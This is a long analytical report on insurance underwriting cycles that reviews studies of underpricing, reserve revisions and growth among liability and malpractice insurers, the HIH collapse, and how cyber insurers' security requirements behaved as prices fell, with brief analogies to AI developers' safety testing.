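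Whether others follow depends on how much of the market is already cutting prices. In Feldblum's example, insurers that undercut their rivals grow by a tenth in a year. If the price-cutters start with 10% of the market, the others' share falls only from 90% to 89%, so they lose little business by keeping their rates up. If the price-cutters start with half the market, the others lose a tenth of their business, and keeping rates up becomes much harder.

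In Harrington and Danzon's sample, insurers that had entered US general liability insurance since 1976 collected only 1.9% of premiums in 1980 and 3.6% in 1982. These small shares make it difficult to blame a handful of newcomers for a whole soft market. To pull prices down across the market, they would have needed larger companies to cut prices too, or brokers to use their quotes in bargaining with other insurers.

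A large insurer that then defends its market share makes losses worse for itself and its competitors. Another of the GIRO Working Party's simulations starts with two insurers sharing the market equally, then adds two more. If nobody reacts, the average loss ratio rises from 74.2% to 78.1%. But if one of the original insurers cuts its prices by 8.6% to keep half the market, its own loss ratio rises to 81.4% and its competitors' to 80.0%.

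Insurers don't always follow. While HIH was still selling cheap cover in the late 1990s, some of its competitors left the market and others raised their prices.

Feldblum also suggests that established companies may deliberately cut prices below cost to show aggressive rivals that chasing market share doesn't pay, hoping that everyone will then raise prices. But the American market has thousands of insurers, and each one that cut its prices for this reason would bear all of its own losses while its competitors shared the benefit. Feldblum adds that insurers rarely monitor what small companies charge, so the companies that start the price cuts may be the hardest to discipline. Protecting renewals is a simpler motive, because an insurer gains from it even if its rivals don't change their behavior.

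### When the theory stops working

Harrington and Danzon's argument about owners' incentives holds only if many buyers ignore the risk that an insurer will fail. In the worked case, an insurer with no franchise value could charge 80 for cover with expected claims of 92. But with no capital, it could pay only 80 per policy in the bad case, when claims came to 200. A buyer who understood this would see that 80 was a fair price for a worse product, because the policy was worth only 80 on average. Cautious buyers would go elsewhere, and the weak insurer would put much less pressure on its rivals.

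Buyers think so little about an insurer's finances partly because guaranty funds exist and partly because those finances are hard to judge. Liability insurance adds a further problem, because the money goes to someone the customer has injured. If the insurer fails and the customer can't afford to pay, the injured person bears the loss despite having no say in the choice of insurer.

Late claims make underpricing easier to sustain. If most claims arrived within weeks, a failing insurer couldn't hold on to its customers' money for long, and an overoptimistic one would soon discover its mistake. The actuaries of the GIRO Working Party therefore expect insurers to correct their prices more easily where claims arrive quickly. An insurer can gamble without late claims, though. In the worked case, the gamble pays because the bad outcome is rare, and it would pay equally well if the claims arrived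 the next day. An insurer could take the same gamble on a hurricane that strikes once in ten years. But late claims give the insurer time to sell more underpriced policies before anyone can be sure the price was wrong.

Easy entry keeps bringing in companies with little to lose and little experience. Feldblum notes that starting an insurance company requires no factory and relatively little capital. Succeeding is much harder, because new companies tend to attract the customers established insurers don't want. If entry were difficult, the number of bidders would be more stable, and insurers' corrections for the winner's curse would stay accurate for longer. Established companies could also expect higher profits from renewals, which would give them more to lose. But closing the market to newcomers wouldn't end the gambling, because an old company whose franchise value has collapsed has as much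 reason to underprice as a new one.

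## Which insurers cut prices too far, and which held back?

Two studies of American soft markets suggest that some liability insurers charged too little and grew faster as a result. Insurers owned by their policyholders seem to have held back in one of these markets, and specialists may have done so in the other. The researchers had to infer all this because outsiders can't see what an insurer charged for a given risk.

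### How to detect a hidden price

Insurers publish their total premium income, which depends on both the price of cover and the amount sold, so a fall of 5% could mean lower prices or fewer customers. Dividing claims by premiums doesn't reliably show whether an insurer cut its prices, because a single insurer's claims vary too much by chance.

Harrington and Danzon looked instead for two effects of a low price. It should attract customers and so increase the insurer's premium income, and the insurer's reserve, its first estimate of its claims, should prove too low. If the insurer underpriced because it was too optimistic about claims, it will have set its reserve too low for the same reason. If it underpriced knowingly, it has a reason to report too low a reserve, because an accurate one would show regulators that it was losing money. In both cases, it has to raise the estimate as the claims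 arrive.

Harrington, Danzon and Epstein (2008), in *"Crises" in medical malpractice insurance*, put this reasoning into two equations:

growth = a₀ − a₁ × price + other influences on growth

loss development = b₀ − b₁ × price + other influences on claims

Both a₁ and b₁ are positive, so a low price raises both growth and loss development. Even though price is hidden, insurers that grew faster should therefore have had worse loss development later. A regression of loss development on growth will underestimate this link, because insurers also grow for reasons unrelated to price. If price explains only half of the variation in growth, the estimated slope will be half of the true slope, b₁/a₁.

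The method misses some kinds of underpricing. An insurer that knowingly charges too little but reports an honest reserve has nothing to revise later. An insurer that matches a rival's price to keep its customers doesn't grow. And if a 10% price cut brings in only 5% more business, premium income falls by 5.5%. So the method can identify insurers that won business by undercutting their rivals, but it can't measure how far below cost prices fell across the whole market.

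### General liability insurance, 1980 to 1982

Harrington and Danzon applied the method to US general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims from people they injure. They had data on about 240 insurers a year, counting companies under common ownership as one. They compared each insurer's estimate of a year's claims, made at the end of that year, with its estimate for the same accidents five years later.

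| Revision to the first estimate of claims | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +18.6% | +29.3% | +39.0% |
| Median | +7.4% | +11.3% | +19.9% |
| Insurer at the 90th percentile | +74.2% | +110.6% | +119.6% |
| Insurer at the 25th percentile | −11.7% | −11.6% | −8.1% |

Harrington and Danzon took the size of the typical revision as a sign that the whole industry had failed to foresee a rise in claims. But the revisions varied widely between insurers. Even for 1982, a quarter of them cut their estimates by 8% or more, while a tenth more than doubled theirs.

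To find out whether low prices explained some of these differences, Harrington and Danzon looked for traits that went with both larger revisions and faster growth. Reinsurers had revisions 43 to 60 percentage points larger than those of otherwise similar insurers but didn't grow any faster, so Harrington and Danzon attributed their revisions to bad luck rather than low prices. Reinsurers are very sensitive to rising costs because they often pay only the part of a claim above some threshold. If the threshold is $1 million and the cost of a claim rises from $1.2 million to $1.4 million, the reinsurer's share doubles.

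Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, showed signs of restraint on both measures. Their revisions were smaller than those of shareholder-owned insurers by 14 points in 1980, 37 in 1981 and 26 in 1982. Their premium growth was also lower, by 7.5, 13 and 3 points in the same years, though the 1982 difference could easily be chance. Mutuals may have avoided the riskiest kinds of liability cover, which would explain their smaller revisions but wouldn't readily explain their slower growth. Harrington and Danzon prefer the explanation that managers of mutuals have less to gain from taking risks and dislike the prospect of financial trouble.

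Insurers that relied heavily on reinsurance did the opposite. On Harrington and Danzon's estimates, an insurer that expected reinsurers to pay it an amount equal to 20% of its assets would have revisions about 16, 6 and 27 points larger in the three years than an otherwise identical insurer that expected 10%. Its premiums would also grow about 6, 10 and 6 points faster. Only the 1981 difference in revisions was too small to distinguish from chance.

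Reinsurance could help an insurer hide rapid growth, because regulators judged its obligations after subtracting what reinsurers would pay. Insurers also use reinsurance legitimately, to pass on risks too large for one company. An insurer that sold risky cover and sensibly reinsured it might also have had large revisions. But Harrington and Danzon measured growth after subtracting the premiums paid to reinsurers, and sensible reinsurance gives no reason to expect that figure to grow faster.

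They also tested the link between revisions and growth directly. Chance affects an insurer's revisions, so they used only the part they could predict from its other traits, such as its reinsurance, debts and shareholdings. A predicted revision 10 points larger was associated with premium growth 3.0 points faster in 1980, 5.3 in 1981 and 1.9 in 1982.

These estimates depend on a few companies. When Harrington and Danzon left out two to four unusual insurers each year, the estimates changed to 1.6, 8.7 and 3.2 points, and only the 1982 estimate stayed significant in the usual two-sided test. The growth equation isn't fully separate evidence either, because reinsurance was the only one of the three financial traits clearly linked to revisions, so the equation partly repeats the earlier finding about reinsurance.

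### Weak incentives or inexperience?

Harrington and Danzon concluded that low prices came from owners with weak incentives to keep their companies safe, not from inexperienced insurers making mistakes. Their main evidence against inexperience comes from comparing two groups of entrants with established insurers in each of the three years. One group was new to general liability, and the other was new to property and liability insurance altogether. Entrants grew significantly faster in three of the six comparisons, by about 30 to 38 points, but they did not have larger revisions in any of the six. Harrington and Danzon inferred that the entrants grew quickly because young businesses usually do, not because they charged low prices.

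This evidence is weaker than it looks. The sample contained only 16 entrants in 1980 and 25 in 1982, so a few careful newcomers could have hidden several reckless ones. Harrington and Danzon also acknowledge in a footnote that new companies have little franchise value to lose. That weak incentive to price carefully should have led entrants to underprice too, so their normal revisions count against both explanations.

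Harrington and Danzon also measured experience by the share of an insurer's business that came from general liability. In 1981, insurers with a smaller share grew faster and had larger revisions, the pattern that inexperience would produce. They set this aside because the difference in revisions wasn't significant. But its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 1.81, the same as for the slower growth of mutuals in 1980, which they counted as significant using a more lenient one-sided test. By that standard, there was some sign of inexperience in 1981, though not in the other two years.

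The findings on mutuals and reinsurance support the incentive explanation, but mutuals may also have kept more honest accounts. Eastman (2017), in *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve Errors*, found evidence that shareholder-owned insurers manipulated their reserves, and none that other insurers did. Mutuals could therefore have had smaller revisions without charging higher prices. Higher prices are the better explanation because mutuals also grew more slowly, but their slower growth was clear in only two of the three years.

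### Malpractice insurance, 1994 to 1999

Harrington, Danzon and Epstein ran a similar test on medical malpractice insurance, which pays when patients successfully sue doctors or hospitals. After inflation, premium rates for three large groups of doctors rose at most 2% a year in 1996 and 1997, but 17–18% in 2003. The St. Paul Companies, for decades the largest malpractice insurer, announced in December 2001 that it was leaving the market.

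The study used 445 firm-years, each one insurer's results for one year. It measured loss development as the change in the loss ratio between the insurer's first report and its 2002 accounts. For policies covering 1994 to 1996, the loss ratio improved by an average of 12.5 points after the first report. For 1997 to 1999, it worsened by an average of 8.6 points, although the median insurer's ratio still improved slightly.

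Growth was strongly linked to loss development, but only among insurers whose premiums were growing. The table shows how many points of extra loss development went with 10 points of extra growth.

| | 1994–96 | 1997–99 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing insurers | 3.5 | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| Other insurers | −3.4 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| All insurers | −0.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Suppose two insurers each reported a loss ratio of 95% for 1998, but one had grown by 5% and the other by 15%. If the slower-growing insurer's ratio eventually rose to 100%, we would expect the faster-growing one's to reach about 112%. After expenses, the faster-growing insurer would have made a heavy underwriting loss on policies that had at first looked much like its rival's.

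None of the estimates for shrinking insurers or for all insurers was statistically significant. Harrington and colleagues had expected the link between growth and loss development to be weaker among shrinking companies. Some of these had probably underpriced before 1994 and were now selling less to stay solvent, while others may have lost customers who doubted that they would survive. Such companies would have bad losses and low growth, which would hide the pattern. In a 2004 study of general liability insurance in the 1990s, Harrington had divided insurers in the same way and also found that growth and loss development rose together, especially among growing insurers and when the market was softest.

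That makes it less likely that the researchers split the sample just to get a result. But the split also limits the finding to insurers that were expanding in the late 1990s. Among those, the fastest-growing had usually charged too little, if the method works. Across the whole market, an insurer's growth rate would have been a poor guide to whether it had charged too little.

### Specialists and doctors' own insurers

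Among growing insurers, those that specialised in malpractice cover seem to have been more careful. Doctors or hospitals ran many of the specialists, and insurers of this kind got an average of 93% of their premiums from malpractice cover, compared with 45% for the rest. In 1997–99, a malpractice share higher by that much was associated with premium growth about 10 points slower and loss development about 23 points better. The difference in growth was statistically significant, but the difference in loss development narrowly missed even a lenient threshold (p = 0.10).

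Doctors who run an insurer may know more about malpractice risks, and they may also want the company to last because they depend on it for their own cover. Lei and Schmit (2008), in *Influences of Organizational Form on Medical Malpractice Insurer Operations*, hypothesised that such insurers are both more conservative and better informed. The results for specialists don't distinguish between these explanations. Harrington and colleagues added a direct indicator of whether doctors or hospitals ran the insurer. It generally had no significant effect, but it overlapped so much with specialisation that their effects would have been hard to separate.

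The earlier findings about mutuals and reinsurance didn't reappear. Mutuals in the malpractice market were no more restrained than other growing insurers once the researchers allowed for specialisation. Many of the doctors' insurers had given up mutual ownership by the 1990s, so legal form had become a worse guide to who controlled an insurer. Heavy users of reinsurance didn't grow faster either. Regulators had been watching reinsurance more closely since the late 1980s, partly because they thought insurers were using it to hide risks, and the closer scrutiny may have made it less useful for hiding them.

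A 2004 study of malpractice insurance by Danzon, Epstein and Johnson also offers some evidence on small and new companies. According to Herring and Litan (2004), in *The Insurance Industry in America*, it concluded that "excessive competition" in the 1990s contributed to the hard market that followed, and that smaller insurers, especially recent entrants, then withdrew. The entrants may have withdrawn because they had charged too little, but small companies may also leave more readily because they have less to lose, whatever they charged.

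### Insurers that later failed

If underpricing brings both growth and losses, we might expect failed insurers to have grown unusually fast beforehand. More than a third of the failed insurers in Bohn and Hall's sample had done so. The evidence from the malpractice market is more complicated. Harrington and colleagues identified ten malpractice insurers that became insolvent and stopped reporting before 2002, and compared their growth with the growth predicted from their other traits.

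Three of the ten insurers had grown unusually fast between 1994 and 1999, five had grown unusually slowly, and the other two didn't clearly differ from the model's prediction. In a typical year, the premiums of one failed insurer, Unisource, were about 26% higher than the model would predict from the previous year's, and those of another, PIE Mutual, were about 29% lower.

The slow growers may still have failed because of underpricing, if they underpriced before 1994 and were cutting back by the time the data begin. Frontier, which became insolvent after 2002, illustrates how this could happen. It grew faster than predicted in 1994–96 and slower than predicted in 1997–99. *Underwriting Strategy and the Underwriting Cycle in Medical Malpractice Insurance* (Lei and Browne, 2017) also found that malpractice insurers with weaker capital tended to underwrite more tightly. So while some insurers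 in trouble take bigger risks, others cut back, and cutting back may be the more common response in this market.

Slow growth doesn't guarantee adequate prices. St. Paul grew more slowly than predicted in both halves of the period, yet its losses drove it out of the market. Herring and Litan report that its chairman, Jay Fishman, said breaking even would have required raising premiums by 30% a year for three years, or about 120% in total. He feared that only the riskiest doctors would still buy cover at that price. St. Paul may have been holding its rates down to keep its customers, or it may have been unlucky. The method can't show which, because it tests for underpricing only among companies that gained business.

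The main results also leave out failed companies. Harrington and Danzon could calculate revisions only for insurers still operating five years later, and the malpractice study included only insurers with accounts from 2002. If the insurers that underpriced most grew fast and then collapsed, omitting them would make underpricing look milder than it was. Harrington and Danzon did have growth data for the failed companies, and adding them to the growth analysis hardly changed the results. They suggest this may be because some of the failed companies had been expanding while others were already shrinking.

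### Do the same insurers do badly every time?

Neither study followed insurers long enough to show whether restraint is a lasting trait. Ivantsova (2018), in *Underwriting Discipline*, examined the results of roughly a thousand US insurers a year from 1991 to 2009. Ivantsova used the insurers' estimates of claims from five years later rather than their first ones, and adjusted for the interest an insurer could earn before paying the claims.

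By 2009, 47% of insurers had made an underwriting profit in each of the last three years, and 10% had made a loss in each. Ivantsova simulated what would have happened if every insurer had faced the same chance of a loss in a given year. In 10,000 simulations, the share with three profits was between 22% and 34%, and the share with three losses was between 1% and 5%. Luck alone would therefore have produced far fewer consistent winners and losers.

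Insurers that lost money in every year from 2001 to 2003 also had lower average returns than the consistently profitable ones in all the other years studied, by 4 to 17 points. The differences became clearer when Ivantsova compared insurers with a similar mix of business, so they weren't just the result of selling less profitable kinds of cover. The less disciplined insurers also held somewhat riskier investments, but didn't earn more from them once Ivantsova adjusted for risk. This fits the idea that their owners were more willing to gamble, though consistently poor judgment could produce the same pattern.

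One of the few exceptions was malpractice insurance in the late 1990s and early 2000s, where Ivantsova found no such consistent differences. This is almost exactly the market that Harrington and colleagues studied. Both results can be true, because an insurer can charge too little for two years and then stop. Together, they suggest that no fixed group of reckless companies was responsible for the underpricing of the 1990s.

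### Growth as a warning sign

American regulators treat very fast growth as a danger sign and add a charge for it when they calculate how much capital an insurer must hold. *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Growth on Loss Reserve Errors* (Barth and Eckles, 2015) found no relationship between the size of this charge and later errors in insurers' reserves.

An earlier result suggests why premium growth is a poor signal by itself. Barth and Eckles (2009), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Growth on Short‐Term Changes*, found that loss ratios tended to fall when premiums grew, but to rise when the number of claims grew. An insurer that raises its prices by 10% and keeps all its customers has 10% more premium and a lower loss ratio, so its growth is a sign of caution. The number of claims follows the amount of cover sold more closely, which makes it a better way to spot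 an insurer that is winning customers with low prices. In a soft market, few insurers can grow by raising prices, which may be why Harrington and colleagues found their clearest results when the market was at its softest.

Later work on reserves also raises doubts about the other half of the method. *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error* (2012) finds that financially weak insurers understate their reserves more than others do, but it casts doubt on the motive Harrington and Danzon assumed, which was to escape regulators' attention. Insurers also adjust their reserves for other reasons, such as reducing their taxes.

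Managers' pay may be another reason. *Insurer Reserve Error and Executive Compensation* (Eckles and Halek, 2010) found that managers tended to set reserves too low, which raises reported profit, if their bonuses probably had no upper limit or if they were exercising stock options. Managers with capped bonuses, or none, tended to set reserves too high. *Earnings Smoothing, Executive Compensation, and Corporate Governance* (Eckles, Halek and colleagues, 2011) measured managers' bias more directly and found that larger bonuses and stock awards were associated with decisions that reduced reported earnings. The evidence on pay is mixed, and it concerns how insurers reported their claims, not what they charged.

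Harrington and Danzon had a reasonable answer to this kind of objection. If an insurer manipulates its reserves for reasons unrelated to price, its revisions to them shouldn't be related to its growth. That rules out most accounting tricks as an explanation for their results, but not one that fast-growing companies are especially likely to use. A company that wants to impress investors might expand quickly and understate its claims while charging adequate prices.

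### Underpricing, fair discounts and bad luck

Even if fast-growing insurers did charge less, their prices may not all have been too low. *Price, Financial Quality and Capital Flows* (1997), a study of individual US insurers around the liability crisis, found that those with a higher risk of default charged less for their cover. Part of a weak insurer's discount may then be a fair reduction for a less reliable promise to pay.

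Bad luck is harder to rule out. On updated estimates, the general liability industry's profit margin fell every year from 1979 to 1984 and was negative in the last two. Harrington and Danzon point out that these figures fit a price war, but also an unexpected rise in claims that insurers were slow to recognise. Comparing insurers within the same year removes bad luck that affected them all equally, but not bad luck that fell mainly on one kind of business. For example, if fast-growing insurers sold more cover to manufacturers, and courts then became more generous to people injured by products, those insurers would have had both rapid growth and large revisions without underpricing. Harrington and Danzon allowed for differences in business, but acknowledge that their measures were rough.

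The same difficulty affects the soft market of 2014 to 2019. Insurance Insider US's *General liability* describes fears that insurers will have to raise their estimates for those years substantially. It also cites a market source who had seen data showing that the average wrongful death claim rose from about $10 million in 2019 to $18–20 million in 2023, after insurers had priced the soft years.

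## Do underwriting standards loosen along with prices?

Some underwriting standards probably loosen when prices fall, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on prices. Researchers can check insurers' reserves against later claims, but they have little evidence on policy terms and the choice of customers beyond testimony from people in the industry. In cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures, insurers tightened their security requirements for customers around 2020 and seem to have kept most of them even as prices fell steeply.

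Underwriting standards matter more than price for the comparison with AI, because a developer's tests and safeguards resemble the conditions an insurer sets. An insurer can cut its prices by a third and still refuse every customer with poor security.

### Policy terms

An insurer can make its cover more generous without changing the premium. It can raise the limit on what it will pay, remove an exclusion (a kind of loss the policy doesn't cover) or lower the deductible (the part of each loss the customer bears).

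In *Are property insurers repeating past market cycle mistakes?*, Snape interviewed Ed Leibrock, who heads US corporate property insurance at an arm of the reinsurer Munich Re. Leibrock said that in earlier soft markets insurers cut prices first and widened their cover only once prices had stopped falling, but that this time they were doing both at once. In the coastal counties most exposed to storms, customers were negotiating wind deductibles down from about 5% to 2% or 3%.

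An invented example shows how much this seemingly small concession can cost. Suppose a coastal building is insured for $10 million, and the deductible is a percentage of that value. Each year there is a 5% chance of a storm that does $400,000 of damage and a 2% chance of one that does $2 million. The insurer charges $50,000 a year for wind cover.

| | 5% deductible | 2% deductible |
|---|---|---|
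| Most the customer bears per storm | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Insurer pays after the smaller storm | $0 | $200,000 |
| Insurer pays after the larger storm | $1,500,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Expected claims per year | $30,000 | $46,000 |
| Expected loss ratio | 60% | 92% |

An index that tracked only premiums would show a flat market here, even though the insurer would have had to cut its premium by 35% to raise its expected loss ratio by the same amount. The *Insurance industry market pricing review* (2002) from the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, accepts that changes in contract terms may distort the premium per $100 of cover, a common measure of reinsurance prices. If terms usually loosen in soft markets, price indices understate how far those markets have softened.

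Outsiders could measure whether policy terms loosen along with prices, because the terms are written down and American insurers file many of them with state regulators. Some specialist insurers were still launching cyber policies without a war exclusion in 2012, and later policies weakened the exclusion by expressly covering "cyber terrorism". But those changes happened over many years in a young market, so they don't show that terms follow prices.

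The evidence on the current soft market is conflicting testimony. Maria Long, chief underwriting officer of the cyber insurer Resilience, wrote in PLUS's *A Softening Cyber Market That Can't Last* (2025) that insurers were removing important exclusions and offering higher limits than their pricing models justified, but she gave no figures. *The cyber market has grown up* (Lucas, October 2026) also described broader cover, though alongside better underwriting. *Cyber's soft market is masking a coverage squeeze* (Snape, October 2026) warned that low premiums might be hiding exclusions and sublimits (lower caps on particular kinds of claim) for businesses that depend on outside technology.

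All three could be right. An insurer may broaden most of a policy's coverage to win the customer while narrowing it for the risk that worries the insurer most, such as a failure at a cloud provider that hits thousands of its customers on the same day. Saying that "terms have loosened" would then be too crude, and an average across all the clauses would hide this important restriction.

### The choice of risks

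An insurer can also loosen its standards by accepting customers it would once have refused, or by entering a kind of business it doesn't understand. This is even harder to see from outside, because insurers don't publish the applications they reject, and taking on worse customers looks like ordinary growth.

In 2017, late in an earlier soft market, Mike Krefta, the head of Hiscox's reinsurance business, doubted that underwriters who mainly wanted to win business would examine a risk as closely as they would in a hard market. He told Insurance Journal that he had heard brokers simply ask underwriters whether they wanted to write a risk. Krefta was in a good position to know, but he was describing a worry and offered no measurements.

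A rising loss ratio alone isn't enough to tell whether insurers have taken on riskier customers. Leader's Edge (2026), a magazine for insurance brokers, reports figures from the rating agency AM Best in which the cyber loss ratio rose from 41.6% in 2023 to 48.8% in 2024, so claims grew by about 17% relative to premiums. Cheaper cover probably explains only a little of that, because in the Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers' survey cyber premiums didn't start falling until the second quarter of 2024, and then by an average of 1.5% or a little more each quarter. The rest could have come from riskier customers, wider terms, more attacks or chance.

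There are documented cases of insurers choosing risks badly. In the 1990s, three reinsurers based in Sydney (GIO Re, New Cap Re and ReAC) sold large amounts of cover abroad, and by early 2000 they had all stopped selling reinsurance. The ACCC blamed cover that turned out to be significantly underpriced and a series of catastrophes in 1998 and 1999. It's hard to say whether the reinsurers chose the wrong risks or charged the wrong price, because an insurer that accepts a dangerous driver at a safe driver's premium has done both.

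### The honesty of reserves

Insurers loosen their reserving standards when they set reserves lower than the evidence supports. The Australian Treasury points out that insurers can often conceal past underwriting losses for years in long-tailed insurance.

Reserves are the best-measured of these standards because they can eventually be compared with actual claims. In Harrington and Danzon's data, reserves became less adequate as the soft market of the early 1980s went on. We would expect this if insurers became less honest as prices fell, but an unforeseen rise in claims would produce the same pattern. Later research found that financially weak insurers understate their reserves more than others do. This is better evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that the practice spreads in soft markets.

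A low reserve can also keep prices low. Suppose an insurer's policies will cost it $80 million but its accounts show $67 million. The managers who set next year's prices may look at those accounts and conclude that the current premium is high enough. If they believe the figures, they will underprice by mistake, even if another department deliberately set the estimate too low.

### The collapse of HIH

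Several standards failed at HIH, the Australian insurer that kept cutting prices in the 1990s because it needed the cash. The company collapsed in March 2001, and a Royal Commission under Justice Neville Owen reported on the causes two years later.

According to the findings summarised in the Australian Treasury's *Aftermath of the HIH collapse*, HIH charged too little and set aside too little for future claims, especially long-tailed ones. It then had to pay claims on old, underpriced policies out of current income, which it couldn't do indefinitely. Its choice of risks also got worse. The British operation began with public liability and professional indemnity cover, then expanded into marine reinsurance and film financing, where HIH had little experience. The British and American operations together lost about A$2.4 billion.

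The Commission also found that HIH had used questionable reinsurance arrangements and aggressive accounting to disguise its condition. It didn't regard the collapse as wholesale fraud. PropertyCasualty360's *HIH Debacle* (2003) quotes the Commission's view that most of the possible wrongdoing came from a "misconceived desire to paper over the ever-widening cracks".

HIH's prices and reserves seem to have become inadequate at the same time, and the attempts at concealment came later, as losses grew. The Australian Treasury's *Report of the HIH Royal Commission* (2003), the government's statement on publishing the findings, gives the failure to provide properly for future claims as the primary reason for the collapse. If HIH had reserved honestly, it would have had to admit much earlier that its prices were too low.

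The Treasury's summary doesn't list policy terms among the major causes of HIH's failure, so the case isn't evidence that terms loosen along with prices. HIH also had problems other than competition. It paid A$295 million for FAI, an insurer in serious financial trouble, and HIH's directors did no due diligence on FAI's finances. A better-run company might have survived the same market.

Outsiders were slow to see how bad HIH's finances were. According to the Australian Treasury's *The rise and fall of HIH Insurance Group*, Standard & Poor's still rated HIH A– in September 2000. Seventeen days before provisional liquidators took over, its rating was BBB–, the lowest investment grade. The shortfall turned out to be as much as A$5.3 billion.

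### What cyber insurers ask of their customers

Insurers often require customers to take precautions, such as fitting sprinklers, and can drop these requirements or stop checking them when they want more business. Cyber insurance is a useful test because its requirements changed quickly and recently.

*A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) divides the history of the cyber insurance market into three periods: one of experimentation, one centred on data breaches and one centred on ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's computers and demand payment. Cover was easy to get before ransomware. Jason Rebholz, the security chief of the insurer Corvus, told IT Brew that a customer with antivirus software and a firewall used to be well on the way to getting a policy. After ransomware losses grew, insurers asked larger customers at least 25 to 50 detailed questions.

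In the hard market of 2020 to 2022, cyber insurers required customers to take several precautions before they could get cover. Snape's *Why this soft market could be the most dangerous yet for cyber* lists multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), protection for individual devices, encryption, tighter control of privileged accounts and a plan for responding to attacks. Snape credits these measures with markedly improving customers' security and lowering loss ratios.

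The loss ratio fell from 65.5% in 2021 to 44.6% in 2022, according to AM Best. But premiums were also rising, by 15% in the last quarter of 2022 alone. With claims unchanged, a 47% rise in premiums would have produced the whole fall. The requirements may well have helped, but we can't tell from the loss ratio how much.

Application forms offer a more direct test. *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) compared three recognised security standards with the questions on 68 forms that insurers in Britain, the United States and Australia used between 2016 and 2023. The forms asked an average of 26 security questions, though some had fewer than five and one had 168. Firewalls were covered by 84% of the forms, but only 40% asked about managing a security incident and 4% about recovering from one.

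Adriko and Nurse compared their results with an earlier study of 24 forms from 2008 to 2016. Insurers had begun to ask more about access to systems, the security of communications and the risks from suppliers. Otherwise the forms had changed little, which somewhat surprised Adriko and Nurse after several years of a hardening market.

That seems to contradict the industry's account of drastic tightening, but the sample isn't well suited to detecting such a change. Of the 68 forms, 39 date from before 2020 and only five from 2022 or 2023. The pooled results therefore mostly describe the market before the new requirements had taken full effect, and Adriko and Nurse suggest that it may have been too soon to see the change. The forms also don't show the checks insurers make by telephoning applicants, inspecting their premises and scanning their networks.

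Many questions on the forms also asked whether a safeguard existed but not whether it worked. Others were so rigid that they could penalise good security. For example, a company that updated its software every fortnight might feel obliged to answer "no" when asked whether it did so monthly.

Competition gives insurers a reason to keep application forms short. One practitioner interviewed for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) called the number of questions a commercial trade-off. Too many burden the customer, but "if you don't ask enough questions it comes back to bite you". A longer form hurts an insurer immediately, when a customer chooses a rival with a shorter one.

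### Cyber requirements since prices began to fall

*Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions* (Rosanes, 2026) cites figures from the specialist underwriter DUAL showing that international cyber insurance rates fell by about 43% from late 2023. If underwriting requirements simply followed prices, insurers should have dropped many of them by now.

In 2025 Long told Snape, "I don't see controls regressing", meaning the protections that customers had in place. That December she wrote that insurers were loosening their underwriting standards. Both can be true, because a company that has installed multi-factor authentication is unlikely to remove it just because its insurer stops requiring it. Good security among customers therefore doesn't prove that insurers are still being strict.

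Property insurance may be different. Leibrock said that in a soft market, companies do less engineering work to prevent losses and spend less time keeping their property valuations up to date. A company can cut these recurring costs as soon as its insurer stops paying attention.

The best available figures on cyber requirements concern multi-factor authentication (MFA). Hinton (2026), in *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind*, reports that in almost every group, between 90% and 100% of applicants now tell the broker Marsh that they use it. These figures show no sign of loosening standards. But Marsh also concluded that the answer no longer distinguishes safe customers from risky ones well, since nearly everyone says yes.

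A company can also answer truthfully that it uses multi-factor authentication and still be poorly protected. Hinton describes a manufacturer that required multi-factor authentication on every account but accepted codes sent by text message. An attacker intercepted the login details, took over the finance chief's account and stole £150,000. Stronger methods, such as passkeys and physical security keys, won't complete a login on a fake website. The identity company Okta found that about 70% of organisations used some form of multi-factor authentication, but only 14% used a kind that resists this type of attack.

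In Marsh's data, customers with the stronger kind had roughly twice the reduction in the likelihood of a breach. This is a correlation based on customers' own answers, and the policy paper that Hinton was covering was written with Yubico, which sells security keys. But the attacks do seem to have shifted. At Resilience, phishing, other deception and fraudulent transfers accounted for 17.7% of losses in the first half of 2024 and 85.3% two years later. These are shares of a total, so part of the rise may reflect a fall in other losses.

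A requirement can therefore stay the same on paper while protecting less each year. This can happen without any insurer relaxing its standards, if each one hesitates to be the first to ask a harder question. That would be consistent with Woods and Moore's argument in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* that market dynamics limit how far insurers can improve their customers' security. Similarly, an AI developer's published policy could stay the same but protect less if the developer kept running the same safety test while its models became more capable.

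No study seems to compare cyber application forms from the hard market with forms from the soft years that followed. Researchers could make this comparison by collecting the same insurers' forms each year, ideally with the proportion of applicants each insurer refused. Until someone does, any claim about whether cyber insurers have loosened their requirements is an assertion.

### Claims of better discipline in 2026

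Several firms reported in 2026 that cyber insurers were becoming more careful. *Carriers showing more discipline even as competition continues*, by the broker Lockton, describes insurers looking more closely at customers' security controls, handling of private data and exposure to AI. Lockton found that median cyber rates fell by only 0.5% in the first quarter and expected them to be flat or up to 5% higher in the next. *2026 Market Trends*, by the broker Brown & Brown, reported that underwriters were tightening requirements in selected areas, although the market as a whole wasn't hardening. Rosanes likewise found insurers relying less on checklists and more on documented evidence that a customer's security was improving.

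Most of these sources have a commercial interest in what they claim. Rosanes's article centers on a new product from the broker Aon that helps customers produce that kind of evidence, and brokers earn their fees partly by preparing customers for demanding insurers. Among the pessimists, Resilience would benefit if buyers distrusted cheaper rivals, and Munich Re would benefit from higher prices.

If discipline is returning in the third year of a soft market, as the optimists believe, it still slipped in the earlier years. Lockton itself links the change to rates approaching a floor. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* also reports early signs of better pricing discipline, but warns that further rate cuts could push the combined ratio for cyber insurance above 100%. Insurers may be getting stricter only because they have little margin left to cut.

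The sources disagree on whether claims are getting worse. DUAL says the average claim has kept getting more expensive. But insurers told Snape (*Cyber insurers warn AI risks outpacing market pricing*) that incidents had become more frequent but less severe on average, partly because companies had improved their basic security. If so, some of the fall in cyber prices was justified, and the precautions insurers demanded in the hard market are still saving them money.

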